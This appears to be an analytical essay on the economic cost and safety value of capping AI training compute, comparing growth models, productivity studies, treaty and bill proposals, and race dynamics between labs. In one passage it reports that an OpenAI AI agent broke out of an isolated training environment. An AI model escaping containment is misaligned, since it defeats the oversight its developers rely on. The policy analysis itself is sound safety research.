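Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation model in which AI replaces human labour one task at a time. It arranges all the work in the economy from easy to hard. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run models determines how many "digital workers" do them. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do, C the effective compute behind the best model, and T the effective compute needed to automate everything. If automation starts D powers of ten below T, then between those two points

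f = 1 − log₁₀(T/C)/D

With D at 5, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI take over another fifth of all tasks.

As with Jones's weak links, the tasks that AI can't do limit the output of the whole economy. Suppose that AI can do a fraction f of tasks, that digital workers are free and unlimited, and that people move to the remaining tasks. Suppose also that a shortage of one task is fairly hard to make up with more of another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Total labour input is then 1/(1 − f)² times what it would be without automation. One factor of 1/(1 − f) comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the other from the automated tasks no longer being scarce. If buildings and machines increase in the same proportion, so does output.

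| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible output (no automation = 1) | Gain from the last tenfold increase in compute | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 56% | 0.19 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 125% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 25 | 300% | 0.60 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

These are upper limits, since digital workers need chips and electricity. If displaced workers couldn't change jobs, the limit at 20 percent would be 1.25 instead of 1.6. Whatever the exact numbers, a ceiling that froze automation at 20 percent would leave an economy that no quantity of chips could make much richer, and each further tenfold increase in training compute that the ceiling ruled out would have been worth more than the one before.

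Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens at the bottom of the table. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which the economy can keep growing without expanding. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work and compute is plentiful, output is approximately

Y = B(Q + L)

where Q is all the compute in the economy, L is human labour measured by the compute that would replace it, and B is the output from one unit of compute. Compute no longer needs people to be productive, so doubling it eventually doubles output. If AI also does the scientific work, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 2, compute growth of 20 percent a year would give economic growth of 30 percent. Growth stays steady and doesn't explode unless the supply of compute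 does.

Restrepo's Q covers every chip in use, so a limit on the training of any one model wouldn't directly restrict it. If developers already had models that could do all the bottleneck work, the economy could keep growing under a training ceiling by running more copies. If the ceiling came earlier, some essential tasks would still need people, and output would stop rising in proportion to compute. The cost of a training ceiling therefore depends heavily on whether models can already do all the bottleneck work when it takes effect.

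### Compute as an input to research

Epoch AI leaves out any effect of AI on general scientific progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concentrate on one kind of research, the search for better AI algorithms. As in Gan's takeoff model, better AI speeds up this research in turn. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in training compute or staff, if

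(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Using published data, they estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on an index from Epoch AI. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means research effort must rise by more than about 15 percent for each point on the index.

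Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume the benefit was near zero in February 2025, and the best models had gained about 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, less than the 15 percent required. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, so a low average since early 2025 doesn't rule out acceleration soon.

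If the condition were met, a training ceiling might reduce growth only slightly, because progress would continue without larger training runs. It might also do little for safety, which is the subject of the next section. But faster AI research would not necessarily make people much richer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as speeding up code, from broad ones that raise output across the economy. AI could improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, while the pace of human work still limited the rest of the economy.

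### What experiments and surveys have measured

Two experiments directly relate a model's training compute to its users' productivity. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks using one of 13 models or none. Ten times as much training compute made them 12.3 percent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

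A second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* paper (Merali 2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 percent, but the size of the model mattered much less. Ten times the training compute cut the time for a task by about 6 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.31). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 percent less time to 6 percent more.

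Dividing these gains by the logarithm of ten gives an elasticity of about 0.065 for the translators' earnings and 0.026 for the other professionals' speed. Both apply only to the work that AI assists. Merali uses a method from Acemoglu to scale task-level gains up to the economy, multiplying them by the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9 percent) and by labour's share of costs (57 percent). Doing the same with the two elasticities gives values for a of 0.007 and 0.003. Ten times as much compute would then make people 1.7 percent or 0.7 percent richer, rather than 26 percent.

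Business surveys suggest a similarly small effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise 125-fold in that time. Even if larger training runs caused the whole expected gain, *a* would be only 0.003.

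These figures leave out some benefits. For example, output statistics mostly miss the value of free chatbots, which people value at far more than AI companies earn from them, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But even if every task in the economy responded to compute as strongly as the translators' work did, a would be 0.065. The evidence therefore supports roughly 0.003 to 0.007 for AI as firms now use it, with 0.065 as a generous upper figure. The 0.1 in the earlier calculation is a guess about more capable AI.

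### Consumption after twenty years

The growth lost to a ceiling depends mainly on whether this low elasticity persists. Suppose an economy with a ceiling grows by 2 percent a year, and that without one, training compute doubles every year. That is much slower than the recent trend but still multiplies compute by about a million over twenty years. If bottlenecks are strong, *a* stays at 0.003 or 0.007, while without strong bottlenecks growth reaches the 10 percent that Jones assumes or the 30 percent that Growiec and Prettner assume.

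A model from the research organisation RAND, described in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), gives an intermediate case. It simulates the American economy from 2025 to 2045 with either AI that only assists people or autonomous agents that can replace them. Growth averages 2.0 percent a year with assistants and 5.8 percent with agents, although the median with agents is 4.6 percent.

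The table compares consumption in year 20 and shows how much wellbeing people would lose that year, calculated with the utility functions from Jones's calibration.

| Without a ceiling | Consumption after 20 years (today = 1) | Consumption lost to the ceiling | Utility lost, γ = 1 | Utility lost, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks, a = 0.003 | 1.55 | 4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Bottlenecks, a = 0.007 | 1.64 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
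| Autonomous agents, median growth | 2.5 | 40% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% growth | 6.7 | 78% | 19% | 8% |
| 30% growth | 190 | 99% | 43% | 10% |

With the ceiling, consumption reaches 1.49 in every row. In the fastest-growing world, people give up 99 percent of what they could have consumed. A planner with γ at 2 counts this as a loss of only a tenth of people's wellbeing, because utility is already close to its upper bound. A planner with γ at 1 counts it as over four times as bad. If bottlenecks persist, the curvature of utility matters little, because the loss from the ceiling is then small for both planners.

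Sytsma reports that the economy with agents is on average 3.6 times as large by 2045 as the one with assistants. This average depends on a few simulations with explosive growth. At the median growth rate, the economy with agents is only about 1.7 times as large, and in 2 percent of the simulations it grows more slowly than the economy with assistants. Most of the extra growth comes late, when agents make up over 90 percent of researchers. The model restricts how independently AI can act, not how much compute goes into it, so it estimates the cost of a ceiling only if agents require larger training runs.

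Sytsma calculates that, depending on its attitude to risk, society would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output to prefer assistants. In the earlier comparison of pauses and spending, removing each percentage point of extinction risk was worth over three years of consumption. A restriction that reliably removed two percentage points would therefore outweigh this cost, although Sytsma's estimate counts only the growth lost before 2045.

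### What a ceiling would leave in place

A limit on new training runs doesn't take existing models away. The second experiment gives a rough idea of how much growth would remain. Merali estimates that AI could raise American productivity by 20 percent over a decade, and attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement in models to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. Repeating the calculation with each source removed divides the 20 percent as follows:

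| Source of the gain | Rise in productivity over ten years |
|---|---|
| Wider use of models like those in the experiment | 9 points |
| Better algorithms at the same training compute | 4 points |
| More training compute | 7 points |

On these figures a ceiling would forgo about a third of the gain.

The part that comes from algorithms is the least certain, because many algorithmic improvements may work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, where A is algorithmic efficiency and K is training compute. If capability equals A × K, tenfold better algorithms raise capability tenfold even when K is fixed. If it equals min(A, K) × K, better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds K. They cite estimates that algorithms have recently improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. A ceiling would give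 researchers a reason to look for methods that suit smaller models, so they may be able to make faster progress on them than past rates suggest.

Developers could also let a model work longer on each problem. In GATE, ten to a hundred times as much compute at the time of use makes up for a tenfold smaller training run, but only across a few powers of ten. Beyond that, the model can't do the task. This substitute is expensive because the developer pays for training once but for the extra running time on every task. In a test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but almost stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people continued to make progress.

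Specialised systems need far less compute than general-purpose models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A ceiling high enough to allow today's chatbots would hardly affect such systems, unless scientists wanted to combine many of their skills in one model.

### Do most of the benefits lie below the dangerous level?

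Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, cites these remaining uses to argue that people would "lose surprisingly little" if they never built AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and more capable than people. He says medicine and physics already have experts and need better tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's generation alone could support "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Aguirre would also cap how fast models run, which would limit how much developers could substitute longer running time for training.

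He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but answers that people can wait until the technology is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. Many of them would die whatever happened with AI, but the claim that almost everyone would benefit is hard to defend for a long delay and impossible to defend for a permanent ceiling.

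AI's scientific record in 2026 is the best evidence against Aguirre's claim. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in one comparison, a 2026 model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released a year earlier. They also suggested in September that AI might soon solve long-standing mathematical puzzles, and AI has since solved several. Mathematicians had worked on such problems for decades with good software, so better tools for existing experts were evidently not enough.

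These results show that more capable models can bring gains of a new kind, which an estimate based on office tasks would miss. They don't prove that the benefits require models above a ceiling. Algorithms improved along with compute, and mathematics is a field in which a specialised system can check its own answers. Aguirre's own plan relies on AI that helps prove other programs safe. A proof also adds little to living standards until somebody finds a use for it.

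How one measures the benefits also affects whether most of them lie below the dangerous level. If the benefit is output and bottlenecks disappear, nearly all of it lies above the ceiling, as the 30 percent row shows. If the benefit is wellbeing and γ is 2, a society that stays at 2 percent growth keeps nine-tenths of it after twenty years. The claim is therefore most plausible to someone who thinks additional wealth soon loses its value, and least plausible to someone who mainly wants longer lives.

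### Why the elasticity could rise

The measured values of a come from people using chatbots, and human involvement may be keeping them low. In the second experiment, Merali also had experts grade the models' unaided work on a scale of 0 to 7. Ten times the training compute raised the grade by half a point, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But people who worked with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' work and made the best models' work worse. A firm that let the best models finish such tasks alone would get much more from extra compute than the experiment found.

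The participants also had little access to tools, and Merali found no clear gain on tasks that required several steps in other software, which is the kind of work AI agents now do. The estimate for the whole economy also leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of scientific progress. But the elasticity could also be lower, because agents may run out of easy improvements and people may adopt new models slowly.

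Under the earlier condition for a ceiling, with a at 0.003 to 0.007, the planner could accept a step hazard of only 0.1 to 0.3 percent for the next tenfold increase in compute, down from 3.8 percent. Someone who trusts current measurements should therefore want a much stricter limit. But if the elasticity rises as it does in the first table, the planner should look beyond the next step, because the early steps are worth taking mainly for what follows them. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2, the prospect of unlimited consumption justified a total extinction risk of 7.1 percent. Spread over five tenfold increases, that is about 1.5 percent each, at least five times what the measured elasticity would justify.

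## Would a ceiling on training compute hold the danger down?

Giving up growth for a ceiling makes sense only if the catastrophe hazard stays down once training compute stops rising. The earlier calculations used compute to represent everything that makes AI more capable. But a law can limit only the computing operations that someone counts, and developers can improve their models in other ways.

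### What people have proposed to cap

Two of the best-known proposals set a maximum number of operations. Aguirre would ban any model that takes more than 10^27 operations to train and run, and any system that runs faster than 10^20 operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22.

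Other proposals limit something else. Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. California's SB 27, a bill State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, includes a similar cap and would make developers wait before using a new model in their own AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

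| Proposal | What it caps | Number | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Total compute behind a model's output; running speed | 10^27 operations; 10^20 a second | No end date, but adjustable |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute of any new model | 10^24 operations | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | 15% | From January 2027, until a lasting policy replaces it |
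| SB 27 | Share of compute for frontier research; research use of new models | Both still blank | From 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI | Capability relative to people | None yet | Looser as safety methods and human abilities improve |

Only the first two are compute ceilings, and both could change as researchers learn more, unlike the fixed ceiling in the growth models. Aguirre expects governments to adjust the number. Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another treaty proposal, by Miotti and Wasil, in which member states would review the threshold at least once a year.

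The proposed ceilings also differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a strict limit on training compute, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. When Aguirre proposed the highest in 2025, nobody had trained a model that large.

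Aguirre chose to cap compute because officials can count it, and because the chips are scarce and few companies make them. He thinks a hard cap could prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but doubts it would prevent dangerous human-level AI unless the cap were very low. He would therefore also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous.

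Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. They call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Jones's planner with γ at 2 would also reject that risk if AI brought only faster growth, but would accept it if AI also doubled lifespans.

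OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious companies don't fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

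### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor G each year. Under a ceiling of K operations, effective compute after t years is

E(t) = K × G^t

Scher and colleagues set G to 3, based on estimates published in 2024. At that rate, effective compute rises tenfold in about 2.1 years, even if nobody trains with more operations than before. In just over six years it rises a thousandfold, which is the ratio of the highest proposed ceiling to the lowest.

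The effect on the hazard depends on the hazard elasticity η, which here has to apply to effective compute. The table starts from a hazard of 0.034 percent a year, where the planner stopped in the earlier illustration of a state hazard, and assumes that η is 1 and that safety knowledge stays constant.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold rise in effective compute | Effective compute after five years (start = 1) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
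|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 8 | 0.6% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 98 | 3.5% |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 243 | 7.2% |

Safety research can offset this erosion. The hazard stays constant if safety knowledge S grows by η × ln G a year. With G at 3 and η at 1, researchers would have to remove two-thirds of the hazard at a given capability every year. Gan's rate of 8.3 percent a month comes to about 65 percent a year, which would almost be enough, but Gan fitted that rate to an example and did not measure it. If η is only 0.2, researchers would have to remove a fifth of the hazard each year.

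A ceiling on training compute slows AI down even if efficiency keeps improving. If training compute otherwise grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year. A thousandfold rise would take about two and a half years without the ceiling and a little over six years with it. The fixed ceiling would in effect limit how fast effective compute grows, so developers would still reach every level of capability but spend about 2.5 times as long at each. If safety knowledge stood still, the cumulative state hazard on the way to a given level would also be about 2.5 times as high, as with Gan's research-share caps.

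It is uncertain how quickly the ceiling would lose its effect. More recent estimates, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, put the yearly gain at 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. The lower figure may be more relevant to a strict ceiling, because every new model under it would be small by today's standards. Over five years, the chance of catastrophe in the table differs by a factor of thirteen between a yearly gain of 1.5-fold and one of 3-fold.

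Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. That one invention was worth nearly two years of progress at a threefold yearly gain. A regulator who lowered the ceiling on a schedule would have little warning of another such jump. A method outside deep learning could even need so little compute that the ceiling became irrelevant.

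The price of using AI has fallen much faster than efficiency has risen by these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. This figure can't replace G in the formula because it measures what people pay to use a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or when developers serve smaller models or accept lower profits. But the falling price matters for the state hazard, because it soon makes a dangerous ability that already exists affordable to many more people.

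### Gains that a training limit may not count

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people disagree about whether a compute threshold should cover post-training and inference (running the trained model).

OpenAI's figures suggest that the choice matters a great deal. The company published the perplexity of its models, which measures how badly they predict text, so a lower score is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late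 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. He makes an exception only for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

A ceiling that counted only pretraining could have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so such a ceiling would be more restrictive now than it would have been then. The historical comparison is uncertain. Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

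*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) nevertheless proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other training methods harness intelligence the model has already gained by learning to predict. A limit on perplexity would also account for better pretraining algorithms. If a developer found a way to reach the permitted score with a tenth of the compute, a compute ceiling would let them use the other nine-tenths to go beyond that score, but a perplexity limit would not.

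Such a limit would not restrict post-training. Ivanov tested how much that matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models of any perplexity, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent.

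Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies' models. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training. A developer might also deliberately raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily good at everything else.

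Counting all training compute closes part of this gap. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, many existing models would already be above the main ceiling in the MIRI draft, which has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for post-training. Without that second limit, developers could keep improving those models.

Inference is harder to cap because useful work requires it. Developers can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each task, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. Aguirre's cap on running speed is meant to restrict this, but it still allows a single system to do a very large amount of computation. At 10^20 operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a system would perform 10^27 operations in under four months. Scher and colleagues mostly leave inference unrestricted so that people can keep using current AI, but they warn that their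 treaty would be less effective if models gained more from inference.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model's training run may be far below the ceiling, even though its abilities depend on a run far above it. A worldwide ceiling would limit this, because nobody could train stronger models to distil from, and distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up. A ceiling in one country would not stop its developers from distilling foreign models. Conversely, the AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil.

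### Why a six-week delay gained two or three days

Anthropic has put a small version of a training limit into practice. Parekh (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

This is probably because the delay affects only one part of AI development. Anthropic can continue its smaller-scale research, testing algorithms, generating data and improving post-training with the models it already has. When pretraining starts, it can use what the researchers discovered in the meantime, and if that makes the run better, the delay sets Anthropic back only a little.

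Gould and Bostock (2026) argue in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a limit on using new models for research would do more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the rule applies to each new model. It is still only a matter of months because researchers can keep using their best deployed model, which is only slightly behind.

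The two-to-three-day estimate shows that a month without larger training runs shouldn't be counted as a month's delay in dangerous capabilities. It doesn't show that a permanent ceiling would be useless. Six weeks without a larger training run is brief, and Anthropic expects to make up for it, but after ten years a company would have used up many of the improvements that don't require more compute.

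Research-share caps are meant to cover what a training ceiling misses. Larsen and Dean count experiments and data generation as research, along with the AI agents that help with them and the customer outputs that are fed back into training. In their example, those outputs take up 2 percent of a company's compute. Under their proposal, the company would log and classify every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would check the results. They admit that many cases are hard to classify, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

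SB 27 has a similar aim, but its limits apply only to research with models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could do their research with new models just below that threshold, because better algorithms would make those models stronger than the older, larger ones that the waiting period allows. They recommend removing or changing the exemption for models below the threshold.

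If efficiency triples each year, this would take longer than they suggest. Suppose the waiting period is the nine months that the AI Futures Project proposed in August. A new model trained with 10^25 operations would then match a nine-month-old model trained with only about 2.3 × 10^25. For it to match one trained with 10^26, efficiency would have to rise more than twentyfold a year. The concern is still reasonable if post-training and distillation add enough to the gains in pretraining, but the published efficiency estimates don't establish it.

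Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill will come too late. It would take effect in April 2027, and one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters has a median date of May 2027 for an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers. They think the bill could gain about a year at most, and call even that quite optimistic.

### Lowering the ceiling

If algorithms make a fixed ceiling less effective, governments could lower it every year. To keep effective compute constant, they would have to divide the ceiling each year by G, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency rises annually. If G is 3, a ceiling of 10^27 operations would fall to MIRI's 10^24 in 6.3 years. A ceiling that started at 10^24 would take 4.2 years to fall to 10^22, the level below which the MIRI draft requires neither approval nor monitoring.

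The falling ceiling would soon apply to very small groups of chips. The draft allows up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, those chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same capability would take about 10^23 operations, which the chips could perform in under three months. Once the ceiling had fallen to 10^22 operations, they could reach it in about a week.

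Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at this rate. They doubt that governments could monitor so many machines and think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre also concedes that his cap may have to fall and that compute could eventually become the wrong thing to regulate. Lowering the ceiling therefore gains time, but this approach becomes more intrusive and less reliable every year.

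A ceiling that fell just fast enough to cancel out better algorithms would also give up more growth than a fixed one. In the earlier division of Merali's projected 20 percent rise in productivity, larger training runs accounted for 7 points and better algorithms for 4. A fixed ceiling would give up the 7 points, while the falling ceiling would give up all 11, more than half of the projected gain. A planner who supports a fixed ceiling because it sacrifices little growth might not support one that holds capability constant.

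### Stopping the research

Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research that makes algorithms better. Their treaty bans work that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect, but allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

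Restricting research would address erosion directly, since E stays constant if G is 1. It is also the most demanding part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues accept that it is normally a bad idea. An algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a useful discovery may come from a neighbouring field. The small number of researchers makes enforcement easier only while people do most of the work. Once AI can do AI research, governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI reaches that point.

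A less severe policy would let research continue but reduce the compute available for it. A training ceiling doesn't reduce that compute and could even increase it, because chips that would have gone into larger training runs could be used for experiments instead.

### Does scarce compute slow algorithms?

If finding better algorithms requires large experiments, a ceiling might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Estimates of faster progress for large models support this, because researchers under a ceiling couldn't use improvements that work only at scale and might never discover them. The test in which AI agents soon ran out of ways to improve a small model also supports it, although people kept finding more.

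The evidence from OpenAI's perplexity scores is less favourable to a ceiling. While pretraining stalled, researchers found other ways to make models far more capable. But they weren't short of compute during those years. The stall resembled a ceiling on pretraining alone, which would have left the company's spending on experiments, post-training and inference untouched. The episode shows that developers can substitute one kind of progress for another, but not that they can do it with few chips.

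Comparing Chinese and American developers comes closer to a natural experiment on how much compute matters. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese research is often estimated to be only months behind. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, as in Gan's takeoff model, Chinese companies would work at a third of the American speed and fall steadily further behind. Their ability to stay close might mean that compute matters less than Gan assumes. It could equally mean that they learn from American models and published methods, which would no longer provide new ideas if everyone faced the same ceiling.

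Gan's square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much a limit on research compute could slow progress under the ceiling. If efficiency now triples every year, cutting research compute to a quarter would halve the speed of progress, so a tenfold rise in effective compute would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1. Cutting it to a sixteenth would extend this to 8.4 years. The cuts would have to reduce the absolute amount of research compute, not just its share.

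## Does the case survive rivalry between companies and states?

A social planner who exceeds a compute ceiling gains only what society as a whole gains, and counts everyone's losses if the result is a catastrophe. A company in a race also gains the customers it takes from rivals, and counts only its own losses. Governments competing for military or economic power are in much the same position.

### Two developers and one ceiling

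Suppose two developers have stopped at a ceiling and equally split a market worth 200. A model trained with ten times as much compute would enlarge the market to 220, but each developer that trains one adds a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that destroys both companies. A developer that goes ahead alone gets 70 percent of the market. The table shows the value one developer can expect, which is its share of the market multiplied by the chance of survival.

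| | Rival keeps to the ceiling | Rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the ceiling | 100 | 59.4 |
| Exceed it | 138.6 | 89.1 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by exceeding the ceiling whatever its rival does, so both exceed it and each ends up with 89.1. If both kept to the ceiling, each would get 100, which is 12 percent more, but either could then gain a further 39 percent by being the only one to break it.

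Let q be the risk that each developer adds. If the two acted as one company, they would keep to the ceiling once q was above 9.1 percent, where 220(1 − q) equals 200. A developer acting alone would break the ceiling at any q up to 35 percent, even if its rival kept to it. Between 9.1 and 35 percent, therefore, a binding ceiling helps both developers, but a voluntary one fails. At 30 percent, each developer gets only 54 if both race, but would get 46 if it dropped out while its rival continued. The calculation ignores everyone else who would die, so a government might want to stop at a much lower risk than the two companies would.

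If q is between 35 and 40 percent, a developer prefers to stop if its rival stops and to go ahead if its rival goes ahead. Neither wants to cheat on a rival that stops, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is against a country's own interest, because the gains may be smaller than governments expect and because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

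A danger that all developers share may also fail to deter any of them. If one model above the ceiling were as dangerous as two, a developer whose rival had already gone ahead would expect 110(1 − q) from going ahead too and 66(1 − q) from holding back. The factor (1 − q) cancels out, so going ahead is better for any q below 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a model of when rivals deploy AGI.

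### More competitors, less safety

This line of work began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), teams of differing ability decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. A team that cuts safety improves its odds of winning, which pushes the others to do the same. The outcome also depends on "enmity", which measures how close a team comes to seeing a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

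In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

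Their results give only qualified support to limits on compute. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms can do more safety work. Restricting resources could therefore raise the risk. This objection is stronger against a limit on a company's total compute than against a ceiling on the size of one training run, because under such a ceiling the company can still use its other chips for safety research.

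The effect of the number of competitors varies between models. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies players who all perish if their activity crosses an unknown threshold. Having two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes all of them less reckless.

### How much faster do companies race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three laboratories into the takeoff model described earlier. Each chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Half of the value at stake is a commercial prize that only one can win. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

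Let V be the fall in the industry's cumulative hazard when all N laboratories arrive a month later. If the laboratories decide together, they weigh V against r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, because one of them will win the prize in any case. They therefore slow down until V equals r.

A laboratory that delays alone removes only V/N of the hazard. It loses r to discounting and also κ(N − 1)π/N in its chance at the prize, where π is the prize's share of the total value and κ measures how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival. Setting the gain equal to the loss and multiplying by N gives

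V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

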